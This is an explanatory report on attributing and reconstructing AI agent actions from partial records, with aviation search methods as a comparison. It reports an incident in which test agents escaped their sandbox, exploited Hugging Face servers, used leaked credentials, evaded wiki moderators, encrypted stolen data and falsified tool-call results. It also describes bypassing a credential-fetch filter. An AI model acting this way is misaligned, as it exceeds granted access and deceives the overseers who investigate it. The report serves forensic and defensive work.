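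OpenAI could still assign some actions to GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably because it had records of which model each run used. One GPT-5.6 agent added a label to a software image at Organization 1. Another copied a few rows of a private dataset into a public one, and a third read ten protected rows with a credential from the message board. The research prototype had already used an exploit to run commands on Hugging Face's servers, and a fourth GPT-5.6 agent repeated it on a different server. Because both models used this exploit, Hugging Face could not have identified the model from the technique alone.

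The names agents chose also confused METR's investigators, who first took "PHASEONE" in the messages to mean a phase of a large project. On their third visit, they learned that it was an agent's name and that it usually referred to the successor of PHASEONE10841, the agent that founded the message board. The successor had chosen a name starting with the same word, so a program that matched messages by that word would have treated the two agents as one.

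### Telling an agent from a person or a script

Before anyone knew who the operator was, Hugging Face had inferred from the logs that an AI agent was responsible. Pace is one clue. On July 11, the agent's recovered actions averaged one every 11 seconds for a full day, which no person could keep up by hand. An ordinary script could, so pace alone doesn't show that an AI agent was responsible.

Adaptation is better evidence against a fixed script. Hatagale describes how the agents tried to make a Hugging Face server fetch an internal address that hands out cloud credentials. When a filter rejected the address, they had the server read files from its own disk, which the filter did not cover. A skilled person could have done the same, but could not have kept up the agents' rate for days. Long written monologues and references to a benchmark task also point to an agent.

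The categories can overlap, since agents write scripts. The control program on Hugging Face's servers was a script, so its activity had a regular rhythm, but an agent had written it.

Investigators can infer much less about the operator from these clues. The operator was OpenAI, which was testing its own models with some safeguards off. In its July 16 notice, Hugging Face had wrongly suggested that the model was either a hosted one whose safeguards someone had broken or an unrestricted one with downloadable weights. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that the company had probably caught the attack "before the initiating humans were put in the loop". He was right that no one was directing the steps, but no human attackers were waiting for the results.

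### Inquiries from public traces alone

Outside researchers have no transcripts or login records, so they depend on what agents leave in public. The best-known case is the German wiki that collusion.wiki documented. The researchers had wondered whether agents that could only open web pages could still find somewhere to write. According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), they asked the AI model Kimi K3 which kinds of software would let someone post just by loading an address, and its list included old wiki software.

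The wiki's edit history supplied the dates. Agents began posting lists of links there on May 24, and a human moderator removed them on June 2. In the week starting June 16, the agents made about 13,000 edits. On June 19 they noticed that a moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, and started making backup copies with names beginning "ZZZ". This reaction is good evidence that the posts did not come from an ordinary spam program.

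Activity stopped on June 22. Willison presumes that OpenAI had shut the agents down, but the end of a scheduled run would have looked the same from outside. A few more edits followed on July 1 and 2.

At first, the evidence that the agents were OpenAI's was weaker than the evidence that agents were involved. The agents had identified themselves as OpenAI's, but a model can be wrong about who made it, and anyone can type a company's name into a wiki. Reuters, as quoted by Willison, then cited two unnamed people who said OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. OpenAI acknowledged the wiki incident but disputed a separate claim that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

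After the report appeared, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the wiki data to an AI agent and had it search for the same odd names and repeated phrases elsewhere, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web*. A volunteer group that includes him says it has traced likely agent activity to at least 14 sites. Most finds consist of a few posts. When the article was published, the volunteers had not tied most of the sites to any company, and OpenAI had acknowledged only the German wiki.

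Searching for familiar phrases can wrongly link agents run by different companies, because agents copy from one another. A shared phrase may show only that one agent had read another's post. The search is also more likely to find groups that resemble the one already known.

Some of the new traces came from records that nobody intended as logs. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, reports that agents loaded a single Vanderbilt University news address tens of thousands of times. They attached queries for an FBI crime-statistics site to the address, along with one user's access key. The university's public statistics page recorded all of it. The page is good evidence of which queries someone sent, but it doesn't identify the sender. OpenAI did not immediately respond to Nolan's questions.

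The researchers concluded that this was a different group of agents from the one that attacked Hugging Face, because it had permission to use the web and the attackers did not. That is a sound reason to separate the runs, but it does not show that the models were different, because the same model can run with web access in one test and without it in another.

Transluce's *Incident Investigations* is more explicit about what could not be attributed. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies the behavior of AI models, publishes cases of agent activity found on the open internet. It found several of them through urlquery, a public service that scans web addresses. One case from October concerns a possible new agent task, searching five archives of historical newspapers. In another, someone's agents analyzed a recording by the jazz pianist Erroll Garner to answer a question from Humanity's Last Exam,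 a test for AI models. One of the two workflows split its code across 42 web addresses. Transluce lists the model and operator as unknown in both cases.

The exam question shows what the agents were working on but not who set the task, because many companies and researchers use the same test. In a third case, models were identified, including MiniMax M3, GLM 5.2 and Grok 4.5. They had tried to register on a US Environmental Protection Agency site and get past its bot checks. They were running a public benchmark, which probably made them easier to identify. Transluce did not establish that any attempt to get past the checks succeeded.

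Swarm traces had stronger evidence linking its data to the Hugging Face attack. One decoded script scanned Hugging Face's internal network, and another piece of code referred to OpenAI's internal package store. Hugging Face then matched the material to its own evidence. The unknown urlquery cases need a similar comparison. A model provider could search the requests and responses it still has for the exact addresses.

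## Working out which sequences of actions fit the evidence

With the records on one timeline, the helpdesk investigators can ask which sequences of actions would have produced them. Nobody saw the database being copied, so the investigators have to infer the answer from traces. Carrier's *A hypothesis-based approach to digital forensic investigations* describes digital forensics in general as inference about a computer's history from indirect observations. In small cases, investigators can infer what happened by following a fixed procedure that also shows the assumptions behind each verdict.

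The procedure needs a model with three parts. A *state* describes only the facts that matter about the system at one moment. In the helpdesk case, these are whether anyone has copied the records and whether the file is public. A *move* is an event that takes the system from one state to the next. The model has rules for which moves are possible in each state, based partly on the agent's permissions. An *observation* is anything the investigators know about a state or a move, such as the file being public at 02:31.

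A history is a chain of moves, each starting from the state the previous one left. Let *C* be the set of histories that obey the rules and match every observation. Whether an action is established, possible or ruled out depends only on *C*, so investigators should first check that *C* is not empty. If it is empty, at least one rule or observation is false, and these verdicts are meaningless until investigators find the error.

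### The printer case

In 2004, Pavel Gladyshev and Ahmed Patel turned this idea into a working method that treats a computer as a finite state machine. *Intensional Cyberforensics* (Mokhov, 2013) describes such a machine as having a finite set of states, a finite set of events, a current state, and a function that gives the next state for each combination of state and event. The method starts from the state in which investigators found the system and identifies which earlier states and events could have led there. It then repeats this step for each of those earlier states, discarding any path that conflicts with an observation.

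*Analysis of Evidence using Formal Event Reconstruction* (James, Gladyshev and colleagues, 2013) retells an invented case that Gladyshev and Patel used. Alice and Bob share an office printer and its costs. Alice says she has never used it and should not have to pay. Carl, the administrator, finds traces of two deleted jobs in the printer's job directory, both Bob's. The other entries are empty.

The manufacturer tells Carl how the printer works. The printer puts each new job in the first free entry of the directory, and it always prints the first waiting job. After printing a job, it marks the entry as deleted but keeps the owner's name until another job overwrites it. It accepts only one waiting job per user, and the directory was empty when the printer left the factory.

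Carl can now work backward from what he found:

| Steps back | First entry | Second entry | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Bob's, deleted | Bob's, deleted | Carl looked at the directory |
| 1 | Bob's, waiting | Bob's, deleted | The printer printed Bob's job |
| 2 | Alice's, deleted | Bob's, deleted | Bob sent a job, which overwrote Alice's entry |
| 3 | Alice's, deleted | Bob's, waiting | The printer printed Bob's job |
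| 4 | Alice's, waiting | Bob's, waiting | The printer printed Alice's job |
| 5 | Alice's, waiting | Empty | Bob sent a job |
| 6 | Empty | Empty | Alice sent a job |

Another candidate for the first step back has Bob's waiting job in the second entry and the first entry already deleted. But a new job would have gone into the first entry, which was free. The only other way to reach that state is for Bob to have had two jobs waiting at once, which the printer does not allow, so Carl can drop this branch.

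The table shows the shortest history that fits. Infinitely many others also fit, since Alice and Bob could have printed any number of further jobs. But Bob's name could reach the second entry only if someone else's job was waiting in the first, and Alice is the only other user. So Alice must have used the printer, even though no trace of her job survives and we can't tell how many jobs she printed.

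James and colleagues reach the same result with a slightly different method. They build one machine that accepts every sequence of events the printer could have gone through, and another for each witness's statement. They then keep only the sequences that both machines accept. Bob's statement that he and Alice both printed rules out no sequences. Alice's statement rules out every sequence in which she printed, and none of the remaining sequences ends in the state Carl found, so they conclude that she must be lying.

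That conclusion is a little too strong. In the model, "Alice" is only a name on a print job, and a colleague using her account would have left the same traces. The manufacturer may have described the printer wrongly. The calculation shows that Alice's statement, the printer's rules and Carl's observation cannot all be true, but Carl still has to decide which to doubt. James and colleagues suggest first restricting the model to what fits the trusted observations, then testing doubtful statements against what remains. The helpdesk investigators could start with the website's timestamp and the provider's bill, then check whether the agent's own account fits.

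### Why the histories multiply

The printer has only three kinds of event: Alice sends a job, Bob sends a job, or the printer finishes one. Yet over 20 steps, these can form about 3.5 billion different sequences. Multiple agents add to the possibilities because their actions can interleave. If two agents take ten actions each, and investigators know the order of each agent's actions but not their times, there are 184,756 possible combined orders.

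The number of states grows too. Each entry in the printer's directory can be in any of five conditions, so five entries have 3,125 combinations. James and colleagues modeled only the first two entries, which have 25, because a used entry never becomes empty again and so the empty ones had never been used. They still consider the method impractical for most real systems. *Reasoning About a Simulated Printer Case Investigation with Forensic Lucid* (2009), which reworks the case in a specialized programming language, raises the same problem of state explosion.

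Investigators can reduce the number of states they must consider by grouping those whose differences don't matter to the question. For example, to find out who copied the customer records, they can ignore which tickets the agent answered. If the simpler model keeps every move the real system could make, anything it rules out is also ruled out in the full model. But it may allow some histories that could not have happened, so an action that the full model would show must have happened may look merely possible.

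Instead of listing histories, investigators can use a constraint solver, a program that searches for a solution that satisfies a set of logical rules. For each suspected action, they use it to search for a history that fits the evidence and includes the action, and then for one that fits the evidence without it. If the solver finds both, the action is possible but not established. If it proves that every history that fits the evidence includes the action, the action is established, and if it proves that none does, the action is ruled out. If a search runs out of time, the history it was looking for may or may not exist. In a 2024 dissertation, Jan Gruber used a related tool, a model checker, to compute which traces an event must leave and which are enough to prove that it happened.

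Neither technique helps if the observations are too vague. James and colleagues give the example of a witness who saw a system in one state and later in another, but saw nothing in between. If the system can get from any state to any other, this testimony rules out almost no sequences of actions. An agent with an unrestricted command line can get between almost any two states, so investigators need observations from between the two sightings.

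### From nine histories to four

In the helpdesk case, the agent, the backup job, or an outsider with the password (who here stands for any person) could have copied the customer records, and any of the three could have published them. That gives nine possible histories, few enough to list completely.

The original finite-state method deals with the order of events. *Adding real time into state machine analysis of digital evidence* (Gladyshev, 2006) extended it to clock time, which this case needs. The two corrected clocks show that the backup job started at least three minutes after the file appeared, so it cannot have copied or published the records in the file.

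| | Agent published | Backup job published | Outsider published |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent copied** | Fits | Ruled out | Fits |
| **Backup job copied** | Ruled out | Ruled out | Ruled out |
| **Outsider copied** | Fits | Ruled out | Fits |

Four histories remain. The mixed ones are more plausible than they look. The agent could have saved the records somewhere that an outsider found, or an outsider could have attached stolen records to a support ticket and asked the agent to post them.

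Someone copied the records before 02:31 in all four histories, so the copying is established, provided the file contains real customer data. The agent takes part in three of the histories, so its involvement is only possible. To establish the agent's involvement, an investigator has to rule out the history in which the outsider did both, for example with a database log that shows the agent's session reading the records.

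If the backup server's clock were less reliable than assumed, the investigators would need another reason to rule out the backup job, such as how long it takes to read the records.

### Why counting histories does not give a probability

The agent appears in three of the four histories, but this 75% share is not the probability that the agent was involved, because it depends on how the investigators divide the candidates. If they split the outsider into a stranger and an employee, each step has three candidates, and the agent appears in five of the nine possible histories. Its share falls to 56% without any new evidence.

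To compare histories properly, investigators can ask how well each one predicts the evidence. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if one history is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. A ratio of 10 means that the evidence is ten times as likely under the first history. It does not mean that the first history is ten times as likely to be true, because that also depends on how plausible each was beforehand. The rule is:

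*odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio*

The file's timing helps investigators compare the history in which the agent did everything with the one in which the outsider did. The file appeared during the 40-minute gap in the transcript. If the agent works an eight-hour shift, or 480 minutes, an outsider who knew nothing about the gap could have posted the file at any point in the shift, so the chance of hitting the gap is 40 in 480, or 1 in 12. If the agent published the file, the gap may be connected to what it was doing, so investigators might put the chance of the file appearing then at 1 in 2. The likelihood ratio would then be 6 to 1 in favor of the history in which the agent did everything.

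If the investigators had considered the two histories equally likely, the odds are now 6 to 1 in favor of the agent history, a probability of 86%. If they had considered the outsider history ten times as likely, the odds are 6 to 10, and the probability of the agent history is 38%. Both figures leave out the two mixed histories.

The ratio is also uncertain. The 1 in 12 comes from the length of the shift, but the 1 in 2 is a guess. If the harness crashes at random, the file is no more likely to appear during the gap if the agent published it than if it didn't, so the ratio drops to 1 and the coincidence is not evidence either way. Before relying on the coincidence, the investigators should find out how often the transcript has gaps on ordinary nights and what causes them.

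Investigators can multiply the ratios for several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent once a given history is assumed. A transcript and a dashboard built from it count as one piece of evidence. When pieces depend on one another, investigators can represent the connections with a *Bayesian network*, a diagram that links hypotheses to evidence, with a table of probabilities for each item. The network does the arithmetic correctly, but somebody has to supply the probabilities, so a guess like the 1 in 2 still affects the answer. Investigators can vary the doubtful numbers to see whether the conclusion depends on them. The search for the missing airliner MH370 combined evidence in a similar way to map where the wreck might be.

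Measured error rates would be a better source of these numbers than guesses. *An empirical study of automatic event reconstruction systems* (2006) notes that automatic tools often offer several explanations for an incident, and that the tools' false-positive rates could help rank those explanations. At the time, hardly anyone had measured how well such tools worked. Defendants had exploited this by claiming that malicious software on their computers had done what they were accused of. Someone accused of misusing a shared password could now blame an AI agent in the same way.

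### When the list of actors or moves is incomplete

The four helpdesk histories leave out the previous night's backup. The backup job runs every night, and the investigators excluded only the run that started at 02:40. The previous night's run also copied the records. If someone stole that backup, either the agent or an outsider could have published its contents at 02:31, which adds two histories to the four.

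The investigators can test this by checking the file's contents. If it includes a customer who signed up after the previous night's backup, the records cannot all have come from that backup or any older copy. The investigators can then return to the four histories, but only because someone thought of the older backup. The calculation would not have revealed that this possibility had been left out.

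Rules and records can remove histories from the list, but they cannot add ones that the investigators left out. A finding that something is "ruled out" therefore applies only to the actors and moves in the model. James and colleagues make a similar criticism of another formal method, which builds possible attacks from a library of predefined fragments. If the library lacks a fragment for some action, the method cannot find attacks that use it.

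Agents make this problem serious because they look for actions that their developers did not know about. After OpenAI's responders closed the route through the package store on July 5, an investigator relying on the company's documentation might have modeled the sandbox as having no way out to the internet. By July 8 agents had found another flaw in the same store, so that model would have ruled out what happened.

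Investigators can guard against an incomplete list of actors and routes by including an "unknown actor" and an "unknown route" in the model from the start, and removing them only for a stated reason. They will establish or rule out fewer actions, but they will see which verdicts depend on the list being complete. In the helpdesk case, adding unknown actors does not change the finding that the copying happened before 02:31, but it does undermine any verdict that names a culprit.

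### Whether partial records can still set a limit

The list of moves would be complete if an agent could act only through checkpoints that recorded everything. Tallam (2026) proposes such a design in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*. A central component checks each proposed action against the authority that people and other agents have delegated to the agent. Controls on the company's network, identities, devices and data then enforce the decision, and each decision produces a signed record.

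Tallam claims that this design keeps partial records useful. An auditor should be able to use whatever records survive to compute a set of actions that contains everything the agent did, though it may also contain actions the agent didn't take. Each further record should make the set smaller.

This uses the same logic as consistent histories, so it has the same weakness. The central component has to see every action, and Tallam assumes that nobody has compromised it. The software that runs the agent also has to cooperate at seven checkpoints, from forming a plan to writing the final record. Tallam acknowledges that current systems all provide only one of these, the point at which a tool call goes out. The guarantee about authority covers "every action realized through the architecture", which excludes anything an agent does by another route. A program that an agent leaves running on another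 company's server, as happened at Hugging Face, could keep acting without passing any checkpoint.

Tallam tested the claim on 1,000 synthetic workflows, using a simulated agent and simulated company systems. In every trial, the reconstructed set contained all the actions taken. This supports the logic of the design, but the test did not include a real agent, which might have found a way around the checkpoints.

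One result also appears to contradict the definition. The set is supposed to get smaller as records are added, but the paper reports that it "never shrank as more evidence became available". The wording may be a mistake, or the test may have counted confirmed actions, which would increase with more records. The paper also doesn't give the size of the set, which matters because a list of every conceivable action would always contain the true ones but would be useless to an investigator.

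Tallam points to *Partial Evidence Bench* (2026) for measuring reconstruction from partial records. The benchmark instead uses synthetic document collections to test whether an AI system notices that its answer is incomplete because the person asking is not allowed to see some relevant documents. An AI assistant on an investigation would need this ability, but a good score would not show that the surviving records narrow down what an agent could have done.

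### Recovering authorship when the logs are gone

Sometimes investigators have only the text that a group of agents produced, with no record of which agent wrote what. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that some accountability is possible even then. Their evidence comes from experiments that *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes in full.

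One technique for identifying which agent wrote each part of a text has to be in place before the agents start writing. A language model chooses each token from many candidates with different probabilities. Each agent has a secret key that shifts these probabilities slightly in its own pattern. An auditor who holds all the keys later moves a 64-token window along the text and scores how well each key matches. The auditor marks a boundary between two agents wherever the best-matching key changes. The shifts did not significantly change the model's accuracy on two sets of math problems.

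In the first experiment, groups of four, five or six agents worked together in a chain, a star or a tree. Each of the nine combinations of group size and arrangement had 484 samples. The auditor assigned between 82% and 87% of tokens to the right agent. Two language models guessing from the text alone got less than 33% right, and the best statistical method without keys got 73% to 77%. Older watermarking methods, adapted to give each agent a key, got between 74% and 84%, so much of the benefit comes from having keys.

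The second experiment used transcripts of failed tasks from the Who&When benchmark, mainly 126 of its 184 cases. The researchers damaged the transcripts, repaired them using the keys, and asked a language model to name the agent responsible for the failure. They asked the question in three ways, so the results below are ranges.

| Transcript | Correct agent named, without keys | Correct agent named, with keys |
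|---|---|---|
| Intact | 35–54% | 33–54% |
| Agents' names removed | 0–4% | 22–24% |
| Boundaries between turns scrambled | 25–34% | 35–37% |

The gain in the middle row is real, but the comparison overstates the technique's benefit, because a model can hardly name the right agent when the transcript names nobody. Even with the keys, the model named the wrong agent more than three times out of four, and it found the exact step that caused the failure in only 4% to 15% of these cases. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably do better. But Llama's poor results on intact transcripts show that knowing who wrote each passage is only part of finding out who caused a failure.

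With error rates like these, an attribution should make some histories more or less likely but not rule any out. The technique also assumes honest agents, and the researchers did not test it against agents that try to suppress or forge the signal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered accuracy by more than five percentage points. *Auditable Agents* acknowledges that its evidence comes from its authors' own tools.

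METR might have had less trouble working out who wrote what on the message board if OpenAI had given each of its agents a key. Keys would help much less in the helpdesk case, because the published file contains customer records copied from a database. No model wrote those records, so they would carry no signal even if the agent had published them.

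## How aviation investigators bound a flight from a few signals

Two air accidents show how far investigators can get with a few surviving records and good knowledge of what was physically possible. They have narrowed the crash site of Malaysia Airlines flight MH370, which disappeared in 2014, to one part of an ocean but still haven't found the wreck. They found the wreck of Air France flight 447 after two years, once analysts had worked out how strongly the earlier failed searches counted against the areas they covered.

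MH370 left Kuala Lumpur for Beijing at 16:42 UTC on March 7, 2014, with 239 people on board. Air traffic control lost the plane's transponder signal at 17:21. Military radar showed the plane turning back across Malaysia and last detected it at 18:22, over the Strait of Malacca. From then on, the only records came from the plane's satellite terminal, which exchanged routine messages with a ground station in Perth, Australia, through an Inmarsat satellite. If the ground station received nothing from a terminal for an hour, it checked that the terminal was still connected. The messages contained no positions, but the ground station logged the timing and frequency of most of them.

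### A distance from each delay

The terminal could transmit only in set time slots. The farther the plane was from the satellite, the later its signal arrived in the slot, and the ground station logged this delay. Inmarsat had added the measurement to its logs only after the Air France crash, to help locate aircraft. Four of the company's staff, Ashton, Shuster Bruce and colleagues (2014), in *The Search for MH370*, give the formula that turns it into a distance:

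*distance from satellite to plane = c × (logged delay − bias) / 2 − distance from satellite to Perth*

Here *c* is the speed of light. The signal travels from Perth to the satellite, on to the plane and back, so the one-way path is half of the total. The bias corrects for fixed delays in the equipment and for the travel time that the slots already allow for. Inmarsat calculated a bias of −495,679 microseconds from 17 exchanges in the half hour before takeoff, when the plane's position was known.

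At 00:11 the logged delay was 18,040 microseconds. Subtracting the negative bias gives 513,719 microseconds, in which a radio signal travels 154,009 km. Half of that is 77,005 km. The satellite was 39,201 km from Perth at the time, which leaves about 37,800 km between the satellite and the plane. The places on the Earth's surface at that distance form a ring with a radius of about 4,800 km, centered directly below the satellite. For the exchanges before takeoff, the method's error in the distance to the satellite was always less than 9 km.

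The same calculation works for the other exchanges:

| Time (UTC) | Logged delay (microseconds) | Distance from satellite to plane (km) |
|---|---|---|
| 19:41 | 11,500 | 36,750 |
| 20:41 | 11,740 | 36,790 |
| 21:41 | 12,780 | 36,950 |
| 22:41 | 14,540 | 37,240 |
| 00:11 | 18,040 | 37,800 |
| 00:19 | 18,400 (corrected) | 37,860 |

In the last exchange, the terminal was logging on again, apparently after losing power, which may mean that the plane had run out of fuel. The raw delay was 23,000 microseconds. Inmarsat's older data showed that log-on requests from this terminal had a fixed extra delay of 4,600 microseconds, so its staff subtracted that. The terminal did not answer the next check, at 01:16.

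### Which part of each ring

The plane could have been anywhere on a ring, so investigators next used its speed to narrow the possibilities. At its top speed of just over 500 knots (926 km/h), it could have flown at most about 1,400 km between the exchanges at 22:41 and 00:11. This rules out any point on the 00:11 ring that is farther than that from every place the plane could have been at 22:41. Applying this limit from the last radar position onward cuts the rings down to arcs. The arcs still ran both north toward Central Asia and south into the Indian Ocean, and Ashton and colleagues note that a plane flying in circles could have ended up almost anywhere on the last arc.

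The frequency readings helped investigators choose between north and south. Motion toward or away from a receiver changes a signal's frequency, an effect called the Doppler shift. The terminal corrected for the plane's own motion, but the correction was calculated for a satellite fixed above the equator. The satellite was drifting north and south, so a small error remained, and its size depended on which way the plane was flying.

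To use that error, Inmarsat first had to correct for faults in its own equipment. The receiver in Perth was not designed for use south of the equator, so staff had entered a northern latitude, which made it correct the frequency wrongly. The satellite also passed through the Earth's shadow during the flight, which cooled its oscillator and shifted the frequency further. After these corrections, predictions for a flight to Amsterdam that night matched its readings to within 7 hertz. That margin is still wide, because an error of 7 hertz corresponds to 28 degrees of heading or 9 degrees of latitude.

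The most useful reading came from an unanswered telephone call to the plane at 18:39, made by the airline's ground staff or controllers, which recorded a frequency but no delay. Davey, Gordon and colleagues (2016), in *Bayesian Methods in the Search for MH370*, compared it with a reading from 18:28, which fitted the course seen on radar. By 18:39 only southerly courses fitted, and northerly ones were off by more than ten times the typical error. The plane had therefore turned south between the two readings, which were a little over 11 minutes apart. Without the call, investigators could only have narrowed the turn to a period of more than an hour.

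Inmarsat's staff would have discarded the 18:28 reading because the terminal had just logged on. They preferred one from 18:25, which Davey and colleagues considered unreliable for the same reason. The readings differ by only a hertz or two, so the choice adds about three minutes to the window and doesn't change the conclusion.

### The probability map

Davey and colleagues, five scientists at Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group, set out to find how likely the plane was to have been on each part of the last arc. They used a Bayesian method to weigh possible flight paths, much as the helpdesk investigators weighed histories. For each path, they multiplied how plausible it was before considering the signals by the probability of those signals if the plane had flown it.

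The scientists started from the radar track at 18:01 and simulated a large number of flights by computer. Each simulated plane cruised on autopilot, with small random variations, and occasionally turned, climbed, descended or changed speed. They did not know how often a plane on such a flight would maneuver, so they let the average time between maneuvers range from six minutes to ten hours. They limited the cruising speed to between 73% and 84% of the speed of sound because experts had advised that the fuel could last until 00:19 in that range.

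The computer then compared the delays and frequencies in the log with those that each simulated flight would have produced. The typical timing error was 29 microseconds, or about 4 km of distance. A path that missed one ring by 10 km therefore got about 7% of the weight of a path that hit it exactly. The scientists had measured a typical frequency error of only about 4 hertz on earlier flights, but they assumed 7 because the bias could drift during a flight. Adding up the weights of the surviving paths gave a map of where the plane was at 00:19.

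They tested the method on six flights whose routes they knew, four of them by the same plane. For each flight they made ten different selections of signals, each with only as many as MH370 had left, for 60 tests in total. The plane's true position was inside the method's 85% region every time. A perfectly calibrated method would have missed about nine times, so the regions were a little too wide, which is safer than too narrow. The result may not carry over to MH370, which was not an ordinary airline flight like these six.

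The tests also could not check how the flight ended. The plane was still in the air at 00:19, so the scientists had to assume how far it went afterwards. On the advice of accident investigators, they spread each path's end point evenly over a circle of 28 km radius, with the probability falling gradually beyond it. That fits an uncontrolled descent, but a pilot could have glided about 185 km, which would make the search area much larger. Of the many assumptions the scientists varied, only this one and the range of speeds changed the map much.

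The frequency readings contributed less to the map than the official account suggests. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau, which led the underwater search, credits them with identifying the priority area along the last arc (ATSB, 2014). Davey and colleagues found that the readings ruled out the northern routes but barely changed the probabilities along the southern part of the arc. Those probabilities depend on the timing, the speed range and the assumption that maneuvers are random. A path with random turns rarely crosses every ring on time, so nearly all the surviving paths are close to straight. A pilot who zigzagged on purpose could still have matched every signal, though the map gives such a route little weight.

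### What the search and the debris added

In July 2015 a flaperon, a part of the wing, washed up on the island of Réunion, 508 days after the crash. Davey and colleagues compared its drift with 30 years of tracks from drifting research buoys. Many buoys that had passed north of the search area reached Africa within 300 days. Nobody had reported debris that early, which counts against a crash north of the search area. Most buoys from farther south drifted toward Australia and New Zealand. The find was consistent with the search area, but after so long at sea it did little to narrow down where in that area the plane was. Adding it to the calculation moved the map very slightly north.

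Search ships covered more than 120,000 square kilometers of seabed without finding the wreck, according to Schuler (2026), in *Ocean Infinity Resumes Search for Missing Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370*. Ocean Infinity, a marine robotics company, searched in 2018 and found nothing. It returned in December 2025, and resumed on December 6, 2026, for 60 days of work spread over periods of good weather. Malaysia will pay the company $70 million only if it finds the wreck. Schuler gives the target area as 15,000 square kilometers, while Gartland (2026), in *Malaysia confirms resumption of Ocean Infinity search for MH370*, gives 7,428.54. The smaller figure may be the area left after the company's previous search.

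Investigators also update the map after a failed search. They multiply each place's old probability by the chance that the search would have missed a wreck there, then rescale so that the total is 1. Davey and colleagues thought the sonar was highly unlikely to miss the plane, except in small pockets it could not cover, so searched areas lose most of their probability.

The failed search is also evidence about the assumptions behind the map. In an invented example, investigators initially give an uncontrolled descent a probability of 80% and a long glide 20%. The searched area contains the wreck in 90% of the descents but only 30% of the glides, and the sonar finds 95% of the wrecks it passes over. The search then fails in 14.5% of the descents and 71.5% of the glides. After the failure, the probability of a glide rises from 20% to 55%, even without direct evidence of one.

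How MH370's flight ended is still disputed. Lyne (2024), in *Final two MH370 communications suggest controlled eastward descent*, rejects the official view that the last two signals indicate an uncontrolled dive. If someone was flying the plane at the end, the wreck could be well outside the areas ships first searched near the arc.

### Air France 447 and the silent beacons

Air France 447 disappeared over the Atlantic on June 1, 2009, while flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. It had been sending its position every ten minutes. Its messages stopped about four minutes after the last position, so French investigators concluded that it had come down within 40 nautical miles (74 km) of that point. A circle of that radius covers about 17,000 square kilometers, a sixth of the area that the MH370 searchers were working on in 2015.

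Even so, four searches failed to find the wreck. Aircraft and ships took almost six days to find any floating debris. Two ships then listened for a month for the locator beacons on the plane's two flight recorders and heard nothing. A sonar search in August 2009 also found nothing. In 2010 a group of oceanographers traced the drift of bodies and debris backward, leaving out paths they considered outliers, and drew a rectangle that they were 95% confident contained the wreck. Sonar teams searched the rectangle and some of the surrounding seabed that spring but did not find it.

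In July 2010 the investigators asked a team of analysts to start again from all the evidence. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how the team combined three ways of estimating the crash site, then adjusted the result for each failed search. They gave every search its own chance of success, assuming 90% for the sonar in the areas it had covered. They could not explain why the surface search had taken so long to find debris, so they assumed a 70% chance that it had been ineffective for some unknown reason.

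The analysts assumed that the ships would hear a working beacon 90% of the time if they passed close enough, and that each beacon had an 80% chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 92% chance of hearing at least one. If the recorders were mounted so close together that their beacons would survive or fail together, the chance fell to 72%. The analysts gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which gave an overall chance of 77%. They therefore reduced the probability of each place the ships had passed to 23% of its earlier value.

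The analysts still had doubts about the beacons, so they drew a second map that assumed both had failed. On that map, areas that ships had searched only by listening for the beacons kept their full probability. A new search began near the middle of the circle and found the wreck on April 3, 2011, after one week. The wreck lay in an area that the ships had covered thoroughly and that had a high probability on the second map. Investigators later connected one of the beacons to a fully charged battery, and it made no sound.

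Stone and colleagues say that planning the 2010 search without their method delayed the discovery by up to a year, though they were judging their own work. The statistician A. H. Welsh is less sure, and asks in *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014) whether the same method, given the information used in 2010, would have chosen a different area. Welsh is more confident that the searchers would not have found the plane if they had treated the area where it lay as already cleared.

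*Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) concedes that a single calculation covering both the beacons and the wreck's position would have been better than two maps. It would also have given a probability that the beacons had failed. By the team's own figures, a wreck in the area where the ships had listened had a 16% chance of having two dead beacons and a 23% chance of going unheard. If the ships passed the wreck and heard nothing, the probability that both beacons were dead was therefore roughly 70%.

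### What carries over to agents

Investigators can also combine weak signals with known limits to study an AI agent. Like the satellite log, the provider's bill and the firewall's count in the helpdesk case restrict what the agent could have done without showing what it did. Investigators can calibrate such records as Inmarsat did, against periods when they know what happened. For example, they can use a normal night with a complete transcript to measure how many tokens and how much traffic the agent uses for each kind of task.

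Investigators can also test their method before relying on it. They could take 60 normal nights, hide 40 minutes of each transcript, reconstruct the gap from the other records, and count how often an action they had ruled out appears in the hidden part. The test has the same weakness as the one for MH370, because it uses only normal nights, and a night when the agent stole data would be different.

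Limits are much less reliable for agents than for aircraft. A Boeing 777's top speed and fuel use are well measured, and they don't improve during a flight. An agent's limits can change within minutes if it gets a new tool or a helper, or if the operator switches to a newer model. When one agent shared the Hugging Face credentials, hundreds of others immediately gained new access. Investigators therefore need to establish what each limit was at the time of each suspected action.

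A plane is also in only one place at a time and has to cross the space between two sightings, which is why six rings could exclude so much. An agent can start a script on another machine and carry on with something else, so a record of it working normally at 02:20 and 02:40 does not rule out other activity in between.

Finally, an agent may try to mislead investigators. Nobody on board MH370 could make a radio signal travel faster than light, so each signal's delay set a firm upper limit on the plane's distance. But some agents in OpenAI's tests falsified the results of their own tool calls. An agent can also hinder a search, as the Hugging Face attackers did by encrypting what they stole.

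Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that the agents took a particular password. If a plain text search has a 25% chance of finding a stolen password, finding nothing lowers the probability of theft only from 50% to 43%. If a search of the decrypted data has a 90% chance, finding nothing lowers it from 50% to 9%. Repeating the plain text search would add nothing, because it would miss encrypted passwords again.

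## What permissions and network access rule out

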